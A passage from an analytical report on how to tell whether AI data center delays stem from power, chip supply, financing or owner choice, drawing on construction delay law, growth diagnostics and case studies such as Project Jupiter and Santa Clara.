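One view is that both parties caused the delay in those two weeks, because either problem would have been enough. The other is that the client's change caused no delay, because the building was already going to finish after those two weeks. The society recommends the second view, which lower English courts have consistently taken in recent cases. Older appeal court decisions lend some support to the first, and the society says it would have to reconsider if an appeal court disagreed with it. The guidance may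 change anyway, since council minutes from the Society of Construction Law (2026) show that a committee is drafting a third version.

The same disagreement applies to the campus whose owner stopped first. On the society's view, the owner's decision alone caused the first six months of delay, while on the second view the decision and the grid both did. The usual American definition seems to fit the second view better. *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in the US*, by the law firm CMS, describes concurrent delays as ones that occur at the same time and would each independently delay the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finish date.

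American analysts also disagree about what "at the same time" means. Under the "literal" theory, the delays must overlap day by day. Once one problem has delayed the project, every other task gains slack, so a problem that begins a day later is not critical. Analysts who take this view almost never find concurrent delay. Under the "functional" theory, both delays need only fall within the same review period, usually a month. Hoshino and colleagues report no consensus on this or on several other choices that affect the result.

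Some practitioners think that the British and American guides conflict, according to Ankura's *Harmonizing SCL D&D2 and AACE 29R-03*. Exponent's *Assessing the Costs of Concurrent Construction Delays* (2026) repeats AACE's description of concurrent delay as the most contentious technical subject in the field.

Outsiders studying a data center rarely have daily records, so they usually have to use something like the functional theory. A company that pauses work in January and receives a grid notice in March might disclose both in the same quarterly results. Unless other evidence dates the two events, outsiders can conclude only that both contributed and that their order is unknown.

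Legal findings also leave out a distinction that matters to forecasters. Contract disputes are about which party is responsible, so nobody needs to separate two delays that the same party caused. If the owner supplies the chips, a chip shortage and a change of mind may both count as the owner's delay, even though the shortage reflects a limit on the industry's computing capacity and the change of mind reflects weaker demand for it.

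### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing down one task because another is already late. Hoshino and colleagues give the example of a landscaping company that sends its crew away because work inside the building has fallen behind. The crew could have stayed, but the building would not have opened any sooner.

Pacing can make one delay look like two. In another of their examples, a client is late to approve the purchase of equipment, and the contractor is late with the steel that will support it. If the contractor slowed the steel because it knew the equipment would be late, there is only one delay, and the client caused it. The campus that slowed down after the utility's warning is the same kind of case.

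A claim of pacing is also a convenient excuse. *Concurrent Delays and Pacing in Construction Contractor Delay Claims* describes such a claim as a contractor's natural response when a client alleges concurrent delay. An owner that lost interest in a data center could likewise blame the grid for the delay afterwards.

Hoshino and colleagues propose checking that the other delay came first and that it either was at least as serious as the slowdown or seemed so at the time. For the campus, that means finding out when the utility warned the owner.

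The party that slowed down must also have been able to return to normal speed, which requires a reasonable idea of when the other delay would end. An owner that keeps its builders under contract and moves its chip order to a later date can do this. One that cancels the order and gives up its place in the queue probably can't, because it may be unable to get chips when the power arrives.

Finally, evidence from the time of the slowdown, such as a letter to the utility, helps show that it was deliberate. Hoshino and colleagues don't require such evidence because these notices are very rare. For the same reason, a missing notice is weak evidence of why an owner slowed down.

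### Four tests from economics

All of these methods need dates and documents, which outsiders often lack. Economists have a similar difficulty telling what is holding back growth in a poor country that has bad roads, costly loans, high taxes and too few skilled workers.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that governments should rank problems by how much they would gain from easing each one, not by how large each one is. In simplified form, their equation is:

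gain from slightly reducing problem *j* = λ*ⱼ* + side effects on other problems

Here λ*ⱼ* (lambda) is the direct benefit of reducing problem *j*. Side effects can be good or bad and are hard to predict, so the paper recommends starting with the problem that has the largest λ. A large problem can have a small λ. For example, very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do little harm in a country where few businesses want to invest.

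The latest-date rule is a simple case of the same idea. In the original plan for the campus, getting the power one day sooner brings the opening forward by one day, so power has a λ of one, while the building and the chips have a λ of zero. Equipment with a very long lead time can also have a λ of zero. A main transformer can take four years to arrive, but it doesn't delay the opening if the grid line takes five.

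Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the approach into a practical guide. The US government's foreign aid agency MCC, the Millennium Challenge Corporation, uses four tests from it to judge whether a shortage is holding back growth:

- Is the price of the scarce input high?
- Do investment or growth respond when more of it becomes available?
- Do people accept significant costs or risks to get around the shortage?
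- Do those who depend on it heavily struggle, while those who need little of it do well?

Camels and hippos illustrate the last test. A desert has camels but no hippos, which suggests that it lacks water.

For delayed data centers, the tests predict different signs for each cause:

| Test | Power | Chips | Money | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High price | Developers pay a large premium for sites with a live connection | Buyers pay more for early delivery, and rents for installed chips rise | The owner can borrow only at very high rates, or not at all | The owner won't pay extra for speed, and may give up power or chips it has reserved |
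| Response when the shortage eases | The site opens soon after the power comes on | Empty halls fill soon after chips arrive | Work restarts soon after a loan or investment closes | More power, chips or credit changes nothing, and work restarts when the owner expects more demand |
| Costly workarounds | The owner installs turbines, fuel cells or batteries | The owner uses older or rival chips, or rents them | The owner sells a stake or brings in a partner | The owner makes no such effort |
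| Better results for those who need it least | Sites with their own generation or spare grid capacity open on time | Companies with their own chips or a reserved supply open on time | Cash-rich owners keep building while heavy borrowers stop | Owners with firm demand keep building under the same supply conditions |

Construction problems leave similar signs. Wages at Abilene were inflated because labour was scarce, and factory-built modules are an expensive way around the shortage.

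The price test is the easiest to misread. *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?* (McCulloch and Zileviciute, 2017) reviewed 55 studies that used the approach. More than 40% of them identified electricity as a binding constraint, but high electricity prices were not a reliable sign of one. A shortage can also result from growth instead of preventing it. Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7% a year while only 24% of its people had electricity.

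Prices also reflect a whole market, so a high price is better evidence about the industry than about a single project. Chips can be expensive everywhere while one data center is delayed by the wait for a substation.

The response test comes closest to the but-for test, but pacing can hide the response. If power had reached the slowed campus early, in September 2027, little would have happened there for months. An observer who expected the campus to open immediately would have wrongly ruled out the grid as a cause of the delay.

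Costly workarounds are most useful for ruling out a deliberate postponement. An owner that pays for gas turbines probably wants to open soon. But a rich company may also buy turbines as insurance, so the purchase alone does not prove that the grid is the binding constraint.

Comparing projects to find the cause of a delay requires sites that are alike in other respects. Suppose campuses with their own turbines open on time and those waiting for the grid open late. If the turbine owners also have more money, either a shortage of power or a shortage of money could explain the delays.

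A lack of money is especially hard to rule out as a cause. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues call the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint one of the thorniest findings from more than a decade of practice. Part of the difficulty is that one cause can lead to another, which is a common criticism of the whole approach. For example, a lender may refuse a loan because the grid connection is late. The owner can then truthfully say that it cannot raise the money, even though the lender would have approved the loan if the power had been on time.

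For that reason, Santos and Hani argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that analysts can judge a constraint only by comparing it with the other candidates. For a data center, this means checking all four columns of the table before settling on a cause, and treating each sign as making a cause more or less likely. For instance, a turbine order makes a power shortage more likely, but it is weaker evidence if the owner has also postponed its chips at sites that already have power.

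## What shows that electricity is the cause?

Electricity is the most likely cause of a delay when a data center's building is finished and its owner is ready to install chips, but the site still has no power. The site may lack power because the region has too few power plants, the lines to the site are too small or a transformer hasn't arrived, and each of these problems has a different remedy.

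### Three kinds of power shortage

- **Too little generation.** The region's power plants can't meet everyone's demand in the busiest hours. This often happens in only a small part of the year, so a data center that can use less power in those hours may still be able to connect.
- **Too little network capacity.** The region has enough power plants, but the lines and substations near the site can't carry the extra load. A new power plant elsewhere doesn't help, though a different site might.
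- **Late equipment.** The utility has agreed to the connection but is waiting for a transformer or for switchgear, the switches and breakers that isolate faulty circuits. Developers who generate their own power can face a similar wait for turbines.

### From application to live power

Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a new campus. Procedures differ between utilities, but interconnection generally has six stages.

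1. **Application.** The developer tells the utility how much power it needs, where and by when, and pays for a study.
2. **Network study.** Engineers check whether the network can carry the load. Suppose the nearest substation has two 300 MW transformers and already serves 200 MW of customers. With both working, it has 400 MW to spare. But utilities generally plan for the failure of any one piece of equipment, and a single transformer would have only 100 MW to spare. The network is 200 MW short.
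3. **Supply check.** The utility or grid operator checks whether power plants can cover the new load at the yearly peak. If they can't, it may set a later date or require the campus to cut its use when electricity is short, as Texas now does.
4. **Agreement.** The two sides settle the date, who pays for new equipment and what the customer owes if it uses less power than it reserved. In some states regulators review the contract, so a dispute over its terms can hold up a connection even where power is plentiful.
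5. **Equipment and construction.** The utility orders a third transformer, which solves the problem found in the network study, and builds the new lines. Late equipment stops the project here, as can a missing permit or right of way.
6. **Testing and energizing.** Crews connect and test the new equipment. They may have to switch off existing lines to do so, which they can do only when demand is low. The utility may then release the 300 MW in steps.

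In this example, a shortage of network capacity becomes a wait for a transformer, so one analyst could correctly call the delay a grid shortage and another an equipment shortage.

The utility could also offer a "non-firm" connection. The campus could then use all 300 MW while both transformers work, but would have to drop to 100 MW if one failed. If the campus can accept that condition, it may not have to wait for the third transformer.

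### How long the waits are

The wait for equipment can be as long as the wait for approval. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways to power a US site, and SemiAnalysis collected quotes from equipment suppliers.

| Item | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | 2 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
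| Grid connection, state medians | 2.5–5 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Grid connection, most congested cities | 7–10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Off-grid gas plant, including turbine delivery | about 4 years | Newkirk and colleagues |
| New gas turbine | 4–7 years, or 3 at the fastest | Newkirk and colleagues |
| Main electrical equipment from several large makers | 3–4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
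| Transformer tap-changer bushings | 3–5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |

The state medians come from the queues that power plants join, because comparable data on large customers are scarce. Large customers go through a different process, so the medians are only a rough guide to how long a data center will wait.

The wait for a gas turbine depends heavily on the model. It is 18 to 24 months for the small turbines that Ghosh and colleagues describe, compared with the four to seven years quoted for new turbines in general. An announcement that a campus will use "gas turbines" is therefore little help in estimating its opening date unless the developer has named the model and placed the order.

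Knuhtsen and colleagues report that two parts alone hold up deliveries of large transformers: tap changers, which adjust the voltage, and bushings, which insulate the connections. New factories will take time to help. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

Suppliers give priority to buyers who pay early. For on-site power systems, deposits of 10% to 15% are now standard, according to SemiAnalysis. A developer without that cash falls behind in the queue. It may later say, truthfully, that it is waiting for equipment, but the underlying cause is a lack of financing.

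### Ways around the grid

Large companies have several ways to avoid a slow grid connection. They can pay for grid improvements, as Meta did when it agreed to fund a dedicated power plant that the utility Entergy will build and run in Louisiana. They can also buy "powered land", which already has a connection or will soon get one, from specialists such as Lancium and Cloverleaf. A growing number generate power on site.

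Newkirk and colleagues calculated when on-site power is worth its higher price. They compared four ways to supply a campus of AI chips: a grid connection, a gas plant, and two kinds of solar and battery system. One kind converts the panels' direct current (DC) to alternating current, which the grid uses, and the other keeps it as DC, which the chips use. The researchers estimated costs at more than 4,300 locations across the continental United States and required each off-grid system to meet the full load at least 99% of the time.

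Its main measure adds the value of lost computing time to the usual cost of electricity:

speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost computing time) ÷ energy delivered

All the terms are discounted, so that costs and energy in later years count for less. The paper values lost computing time at $2.40 per chip-hour, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip. A campus with 100,000 chips needs about 131 MW at its peak. A year's delay costs it:

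100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 = $2.1 billion

That is about $175 million a month. The off-grid DC system in West Texas produces electricity at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, while industrial customers in Houston pay 5.5 cents for grid power. On the paper's figures, the difference would cost the campus a little under $200 million a year. Opening one month sooner would therefore cover almost a year of the extra electricity cost.

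The grid was usually the cheapest option when the cost of lost computing time was left out. With that cost included, the DC solar system was cheapest at 85% of locations. The grid was cheapest at the other 15%, in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power is cheap and the estimated wait for grid power is about three years.

Gas did badly because of the turbine shortage. The paper assumes that turbines take 36 months to arrive and that 30% of a 40-month construction job, or 12 months of work, has to wait for them, for a total of 48 months. When the researchers cut the total to 36 months, gas was cheapest at 35% of locations, solar at 56% and the grid at 9%.

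The results depend on the assumption that chips would otherwise sit idle. If the owner can use them at another site, or couldn't have obtained them anyway, the delay costs far less than $2.1 billion a year. At the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61.

The two-year solar schedule is also optimistic for a large campus. The paper assumes that developers can easily acquire the land, possibly thousands of acres, and it doesn't model local differences in permitting. Some of the DC safety equipment isn't yet on the market. The developers of Stargate Abilene and Project Jupiter both chose gas, which suggests that solar's projected speed was not enough to persuade them.

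### Needing less from the grid

A developer can also ask the utility for less power. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) presents a model that finds the smallest grid connection a campus needs, given a fixed budget for solar panels and batteries. The model also allows some computing work to be postponed by a few hours.

With $100 million to spend, a campus with steady demand could reduce its connection by only about 6%, while one whose demand varied more over the day could reduce it by 13.3%. A battery can cover a short peak and recharge afterwards, but it has little chance to recharge at an AI campus that runs near full power all day.

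Flexible computing work can replace part of the battery. With a $10 million budget, the model's plan used 15.3 megawatt-hours of batteries and reduced the connection by 4.43%. When 5% of the work could wait up to an hour, the plan used only 4.87 megawatt-hours of batteries and reduced the connection by 4.84%.

These reductions would help a campus that is slightly short of power, but not the 300 MW campus in the earlier example, which can get only 100 MW of firm power. Replacing the grid entirely would cost an owner far more. The savings that Newkirk and colleagues report for DC equipment imply a lifetime energy cost of roughly $2.5 billion for the 131 MW campus in West Texas.

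### When a grid limit is a ceiling

A site faces a power ceiling when extra money can't get it more power by its planned date. A late grid connection is a ceiling only if no alternative would be ready by then. That depends on how early the owner learns of the problem.

The campus that planned to open on 1 June 2027 learned in February 2027 that its grid connection would be nine months late. If the owner ordered a solar and battery system at once, it would be ready around February 2029, long after the grid connection. A gas plant with new turbines would take until 2031. Batteries alone can arrive in 9 to 15 months, but they can't supply a campus with no other source of power. Unless the owner can rent generators and get permission to run them, the campus can't open until the grid connection is ready.

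If the utility had given its warning in February 2025, the owner would have had 28 months, enough for the two-year solar schedule. The owner could then have worked around the same grid delay, though at a high cost. An owner who knew about the delay and did nothing until 2027 would share responsibility for the late opening.

A power limit at one site also doesn't necessarily limit the company that owns the chips, because the company may have power elsewhere. Whether power limits the whole industry depends on how total power supply compares with total chip supply.

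### Signs in a project's timeline

A finished building without a live supply is the most visible sign of a power delay, but it doesn't prove that power is the cause, because an owner with no chips has little reason to hurry the utility. Power is more likely to be the cause if the substation is unfinished and the owner has chips or a customer ready.

A later power delivery date from the utility is better evidence, especially if it appears in a document written before any slowdown at the site. Utilities also move dates at the customer's request, so the document should give a reason for the change.

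Temporary generators suggest that the owner wants to open before the permanent supply is ready. Nearly every data center has backup diesel generators, so a permit to run them continuously or a long-term fuel contract is much stronger evidence than the generators themselves.

An owner who changes the power source late in a project probably had trouble with the original one. The change can itself add months, because it may require new permits and a new electrical design.

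Finally, other customers on the same network may be late too. If a factory and two rival data centers near one substation all receive later dates, one owner's doubts about demand can't explain all three delays. A new rule can produce the same pattern, though, and new transformers won't end delays caused by a rule. In August 2026, BloombergNEF analysts thought a pause on data centers in Texas put 20% of the US pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

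### Empty buildings in Santa Clara

Two buildings in Santa Clara, California, are a clear example of a grid delay. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that both were standing empty because the city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, couldn't yet supply them. Digital Realty owned one and Stack Infrastructure the other, and each was designed for 48 MW. Digital Realty had applied to build in 2019.

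The two owners are competitors, so a change of plans at one company would not explain both empty buildings. The utility was also working on a fix, a $450 million network upgrade due to be finished in 2028. This points to a shortage of network capacity in the city. Until the upgrade is finished, the buildings can open fully only if the utility finds capacity elsewhere on its network.

### NEXTDC in Melbourne

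The stalled power line at NEXTDC's M3 site in Melbourne also points to a network problem. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation because customers had already signed for the capacity that NEXTDC removed from its guidance. NEXTDC also had a reason to want the line quickly, since its revenue depended on opening on time.

### Loughton

The cause is harder to establish at Loughton, northeast of London. In September 2025 the neocloud Nscale and Microsoft announced a 50 MW site there with about 23,000 Nvidia chips, due in early 2027. Microsoft later withdrew, a decision related to its wider spending plans.

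A late connection at Loughton is not enough to attribute the delay to electricity. If the utility moved the connection date before Microsoft withdrew, the grid could have delayed the project and perhaps caused Microsoft to leave. If the date moved afterwards, Nscale may have had less need for the power.

### A 12-day delay in Georgia

OpenAI's $20 billion project near the Georgia coast shows how a headline about power can mislead. On 13 August 2026, Georgia Power postponed the start of its 25-year contract to supply the site, one day before the contract was due to take effect (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

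The state's Public Service Commission had signaled that it would object to the contract as written. A formal objection would have triggered a 30-day delay. By postponing voluntarily, the utility gave itself 12 days, until 26 August, to satisfy the regulators.

The reported reason for the postponement was the regulators' concern about the contract. There was no reported shortage of generation, network capacity or equipment, although the data center would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta and supplying it could strain the grid. The project was at the agreement stage, and a 12-day delay is unlikely to matter to a campus that still has to be built.

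### Project Jupiter

The buildings at Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned 2.45 GW campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, had no power in early November 2026 (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*). The lack of electricity is the main obstacle to opening them, but the grid did not cause it, because the developers planned from the start to generate the power on site.

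The first plan relied on gas turbines. The developers applied for air permits in November 2025 and hoped to start operating by the end of 2026. For one of the two power plants, they listed 34 turbines from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase", so they apparently had not secured the turbines.

In April 2026, after the trouble with the air permits, Oracle switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The switch meant applying for a new air permit.

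The gas was supposed to come through a new pipeline about 18 miles long. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*, gives its original cost as $60 million, a tiny amount compared with the $165 billion the developers say they could invest in the campus. A contract from September 2025 set a start date of 15 August 2026. The pipeline company, Transwestern, applied for fast federal approval in January 2026.

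After the state refused Transwestern a route across public land and federal regulators began a full review, the company said in sworn filings that it had no workable alternative route, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The state land commissioner later refused a second time. Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that on 14 August, the day before gas was supposed to flow, the company postponed the start to 1 February 2027.

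The air permit was also delayed. In July, state officials scheduled a public hearing for 19 October (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Opponents objected to the campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year. The New Mexico Supreme Court halted the permit process on 23 August (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). It lifted the halt on 17 September and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

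In early November the state and the developers asked to postpone the hearing. It was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down. They may have been timing the permit to match the arrival of the gas. If the gas can't arrive before February 2027, they lose little by taking longer over the permit. They may also have needed more time for other reasons.

### Why it is not a grid delay

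Project Jupiter has power only once three things are in place:

power date = latest of (fuel cells, air permit, gas supply)

A shorter wait for a grid connection from the local utility would not bring the gas sooner or settle the air permit. Permits are the underlying cause of the delay because they hold up the power the data center needs to open.

Project Jupiter's on-site generation is late. A forecaster who recorded the project as a grid delay might expect on-site generation to solve the problem, because it is a common remedy for grid delays.

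The cause of the delay also changes over time. Permit trouble had already made the original goal of operating by the end of 2026 unrealistic. Even if the pipeline had opened on schedule in August, the fuel cells would still have had no air permit. The pipeline accounts only for the delay after the date when that permit would otherwise have let the campus start.

### Which opening date to believe

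Estimates for the project differ by about two years, partly because they describe different events.

| Source of the date | When given | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline contract | September 2025 | Gas available | 15 August 2026 |
| Oracle | June 2026 | Delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| SemiAnalysis | June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Transwestern | August 2026 | Gas available | 1 February 2027 |
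| Energy Aspects | August 2026 | Gas available | Second half of 2027 at the earliest |

Energy Aspects, a research firm, said the February date might be unrealistic and warned that the pipeline could be cancelled without progress in the following months, according to 杨 in *甲骨文一度跌5%，“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道延期*. SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic in July, when it found problems with all four backup plans it examined for the gas supply and warned of a delay of one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

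The state's two refusals may not be final, because federal approval would allow Transwestern to seek the land it needs through the courts. The US Supreme Court ruled in *PennEast* (2021) that this power extends to state-owned land. On 5 October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged the federal environmental assessment because it left out the effects of the data center itself, and argued that the pipeline might need a longer environmental study.

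Oracle's target for the first half of 2027 looks too early because it leaves almost no time between the earliest plausible gas delivery and the handover to the customer. The 2029 forecast is possible but assumes a slow review. A range from late 2027 to 2029 fits the evidence better than either date alone.

### Oracle's force majeure notice

In September 2026, Oracle sent the campus's developer a force majeure notice. The notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus missed a 2028 target date, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). It did not mean that Oracle wanted to leave the project. Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule", and the developer's parent company, Blue Owl, said its financial commitments hadn't changed.

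The 2028 target is hard to reconcile with Oracle's earlier guidance of the first half of 2027, though the 2027 date may refer to the first buildings and the 2028 date to the whole campus. Oracle's statement is compatible with either date, so it doesn't help much with a forecast.

The notice is weak evidence of the cause. It could protect Oracle only if the problem was outside the company's control, so Oracle had a financial reason to emphasize the pipeline. Oracle also had less cash to spare than its largest rivals, after spending $5 billion more than it took in during the previous quarter.

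### Gas by truck

Oracle's search for another gas supply is better evidence that it wanted to open the campus. In October it was considering trucking in gas (Gentin, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, 2026). Oracle already does this at a data center near Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas (Nexithon Technologies, *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline*, 2026). An owner who wanted to postpone the project would have little reason to consider paying that much.

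Trucks could probably supply gas to only part of the campus. If one truck carried 400 dekatherms, replacing the pipeline's 400,000 dekatherms a day would take 1,000 daily deliveries. If each of the four main buildings used a quarter of the gas, supplying one would take about 250 deliveries a day.

The missing pipeline may therefore limit power for the full campus but not for its first building. That building would still need an air permit before its fuel cells could run on trucked gas.

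## What shows that chip supply is the cause?

The clearest sign of a chip shortage is a data hall that has power but stays empty because a supplier is late with the servers. Such evidence is hard to get because servers arrive last and are kept indoors. Industry-wide evidence comes mainly from estimates of chip sales.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip goes through four main steps before it reaches a data center.

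1. **Logic wafers.** A wafer is a disc of silicon that a factory cuts into the parts that do the computing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers.
2. **High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks of fast memory that feed data to those parts.
3. **Packaging.** TSMC mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them.
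4. **Server assembly.** Nvidia, or a company such as Dell or Supermicro, builds the chips into servers. The most common system for Nvidia's Blackwell chips holds 72 of them in one rack.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If delivery and installation take another three months, a chip that goes into use in early December began as a wafer in about May. Suppliers can't respond quickly to higher demand, since a new chip factory takes more than two years to build.

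### Why memory is the tightest step

Memory is probably the tightest constraint on AI chip supply in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was packaging. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in that period. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the scarcer input. By May 2026 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and both Epoch AI and the IEA expected the shortage to continue through 2027.

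Chip packaging has kept improving. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* uses figures from the research firm TrendForce to project that TSMC's packaging shortfall will narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

The same four chip designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. The 90% share doesn't prove there is a shortage, because hardly anyone else buys HBM. But it means the designers can't get much more HBM by outbidding other industries, as they can outbid phone and PC makers for logic wafers. They have to wait for new production lines. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines, including the machines that print the circuits, and such a costly workaround suggests that the constraint is real.

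The supply of logic chips is likely to tighten next. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a more advanced manufacturing process than its Blackwell chips, and AI chips will take up a larger share of capacity at the factories that can run that process.

### How suppliers divide the chips

Chip suppliers mostly favor buyers who committed early and can show that they will pay. Nvidia is one of those buyers. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026) that Nvidia had secured most of TSMC's newest capacity and most of the HBM by committing before its rivals. A summary of his figures by 2ooks, in *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, puts Nvidia's share of that TSMC capacity at more than 70% by 2027. So a data center designed for Google's or Amazon's own chips could run short of chips while one designed for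 Nvidia's does not.

Customers further down the chain make similar commitments. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic agreed to take about 3.5 GW of Google's TPU chips from 2027. Broadcom, which helps Google produce those chips, has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the first $35 billion, for a single gigawatt, closed in June 2026. Mytton (2026) notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that Amazon told investors its Trainium3 chip was nearly fully subscribed, although it had only started shipping that year. A company that decides in late 2026 to build a data center is competing for the chips left over from these deals.

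Suppliers also prefer customers they believe can pay. According to Patel, providers of computing capacity refused to sign with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Anthropic, by contrast, had been cautious about committing to capacity because it wanted to avoid bankruptcy. When its revenue grew faster than expected, it had to look to lower-quality providers and short-term deals.

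Export rules limit who can buy advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since 2022, though it has changed the details several times. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, an exporter selling Nvidia's H200 there has to show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers. A Chinese data center may therefore lack chips because a license is pending, and higher output from TSMC would help only indirectly.

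A company that says it can't get chips may be facing a worldwide shortage, or it may have ordered late, lacked credit or fallen under an export ban. Only a worldwide shortage means the industry as a whole will have less computing capacity.

### What a chip shortage looks like on site

A chip shortage rarely leaves a site half-built, because companies buy servers when the building is nearly ready. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Amazon's managers have said the company typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data center enters service. Companies may reserve chips years ahead but have little reason to take delivery early, since chips lose value as better ones come out.

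The campus described earlier expects its building on 1 April 2027, its chips on 1 May and its power on 1 June. On 1 March the chip supplier says the servers will be six months late. The chips had one month of slack, so the opening moves by five months, from 1 June to 1 November. The owner could slow construction but has a good reason to let the builders finish, because it can use any suitable chips it finds in the meantime only if the halls have power. From June to November the campus has a finished building and live power, but its halls are empty.

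An unfinished building makes a chip shortage less likely as the cause but doesn't rule it out, because an owner who learned of a long chip delay a year or two in advance might well slow construction.

A chip shortage also often delays only part of a campus. A 300 MW campus with a missing substation may have no power at all, but one that receives a third of its servers on time can run at about 100 MW. An owner short of new chips may fill a hall with older ones instead.

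Old chips in a new data center hall suggest a shortage of chips, but replacing old chips with new ones in an existing hall suggests a shortage of power. Companies have a reason to make this replacement when power is scarce, and BloombergNEF has described it as an option, according to Bryant. Nvidia's B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, so a company can roughly triple a hall's output without using more power.

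Empty space inside a new data center can be normal. In late 2025, Microsoft showed visitors around Fairwater 2, its new site near Atlanta, for the interview *How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. One section of the building had no racks or servers, as one would expect if the company was filling the site in stages. It is more useful to measure how long a hall stays empty after its planned opening date.

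A hall may stay empty for a long time for reasons other than a chip shortage. It may have failed its tests, the network equipment may be missing, or the owner may have no customer. The owner may also have postponed the chip delivery, as the owner in the earlier example did after hearing that the grid connection would be late. The best evidence of a shortage is a supplier's notice that chips ordered on time will arrive late. This evidence is stronger if other buyers of the same chip have received similar notices.

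### Why there are so few documented cases

Few public sources document large AI data centers that had power but opened late mainly because they lacked chips. None of the projects described so far is a clear example. Santa Clara's empty buildings lacked power, and the chip-related problem at Denton was a redesign rather than a shortage.

A chip shortage can be hard to notice because outsiders rarely see inside a data center, and a slow increase in servers attracts less attention than an idle building site. A company with several sites can also send its chips to whichever is ready, so a shortage makes many halls fill a little more slowly instead of leaving one empty.

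A chip shortage also has much of its effect before construction begins. A company that can reserve only 2 GW of chips has little reason to build 3 GW of data centers. The third gigawatt is never given an opening date, so it isn't counted as late. Delay statistics therefore understate how much chips limit the industry.

It is also possible that chips caused few delays in this period. Patel, who believes chips are the main limit on growth, said in March 2026 that late data centers were causing some cloud companies to deliver less computing capacity than they had promised.

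### Waiting for a new chip

A chip can be late because the supplier is still developing it or has only just begun to make it. This affects every buyer, including those with reserved supply. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia recorded no sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and had only recently started shipping them by late October. A hall designed for Rubin and due to open in July would almost certainly have missed its date, no matter how early its owner ordered the chips.

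A new chip can also delay the building. Nvidia's H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, the B200 1,200 watts and the B300 1,400 watts. The chips in a rack of 72 B200s therefore need about 86 kilowatts, and those in a rack of 72 B300s about 101. The cooling system has to remove all of this power as heat. A builder who has installed pipes and cables for one generation may have to replace some of them for the next.

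Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that the coming Vera Rubin Ultra system would have very different power density and cooling needs. He gave this as a reason not to build everything to one specification. Microsoft preferred to add capacity over time, which can look like hesitation from outside, so that it would not be stuck with many buildings designed for old chips.

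| | Shortage of an existing chip | Late new chip | Redesign for a new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the site | Power and cooling ready, halls empty or partly full | Power and cooling ready, halls empty | Cooling or electrical work unfinished |
| Other buyers | Those with reserved supply open on time | All buyers of that chip wait | Sites that keep the older design open on time |
| What would speed up the opening | A larger allocation | Accepting an older chip | Faster building work, or keeping the older design |

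In the last two cases, the owner could often open sooner with chips that are already on sale. If it waits for better ones instead, the delay is partly a choice. Waiting can be sensible when a new generation can do much more computing with the same power.

### Converting chip sales into power

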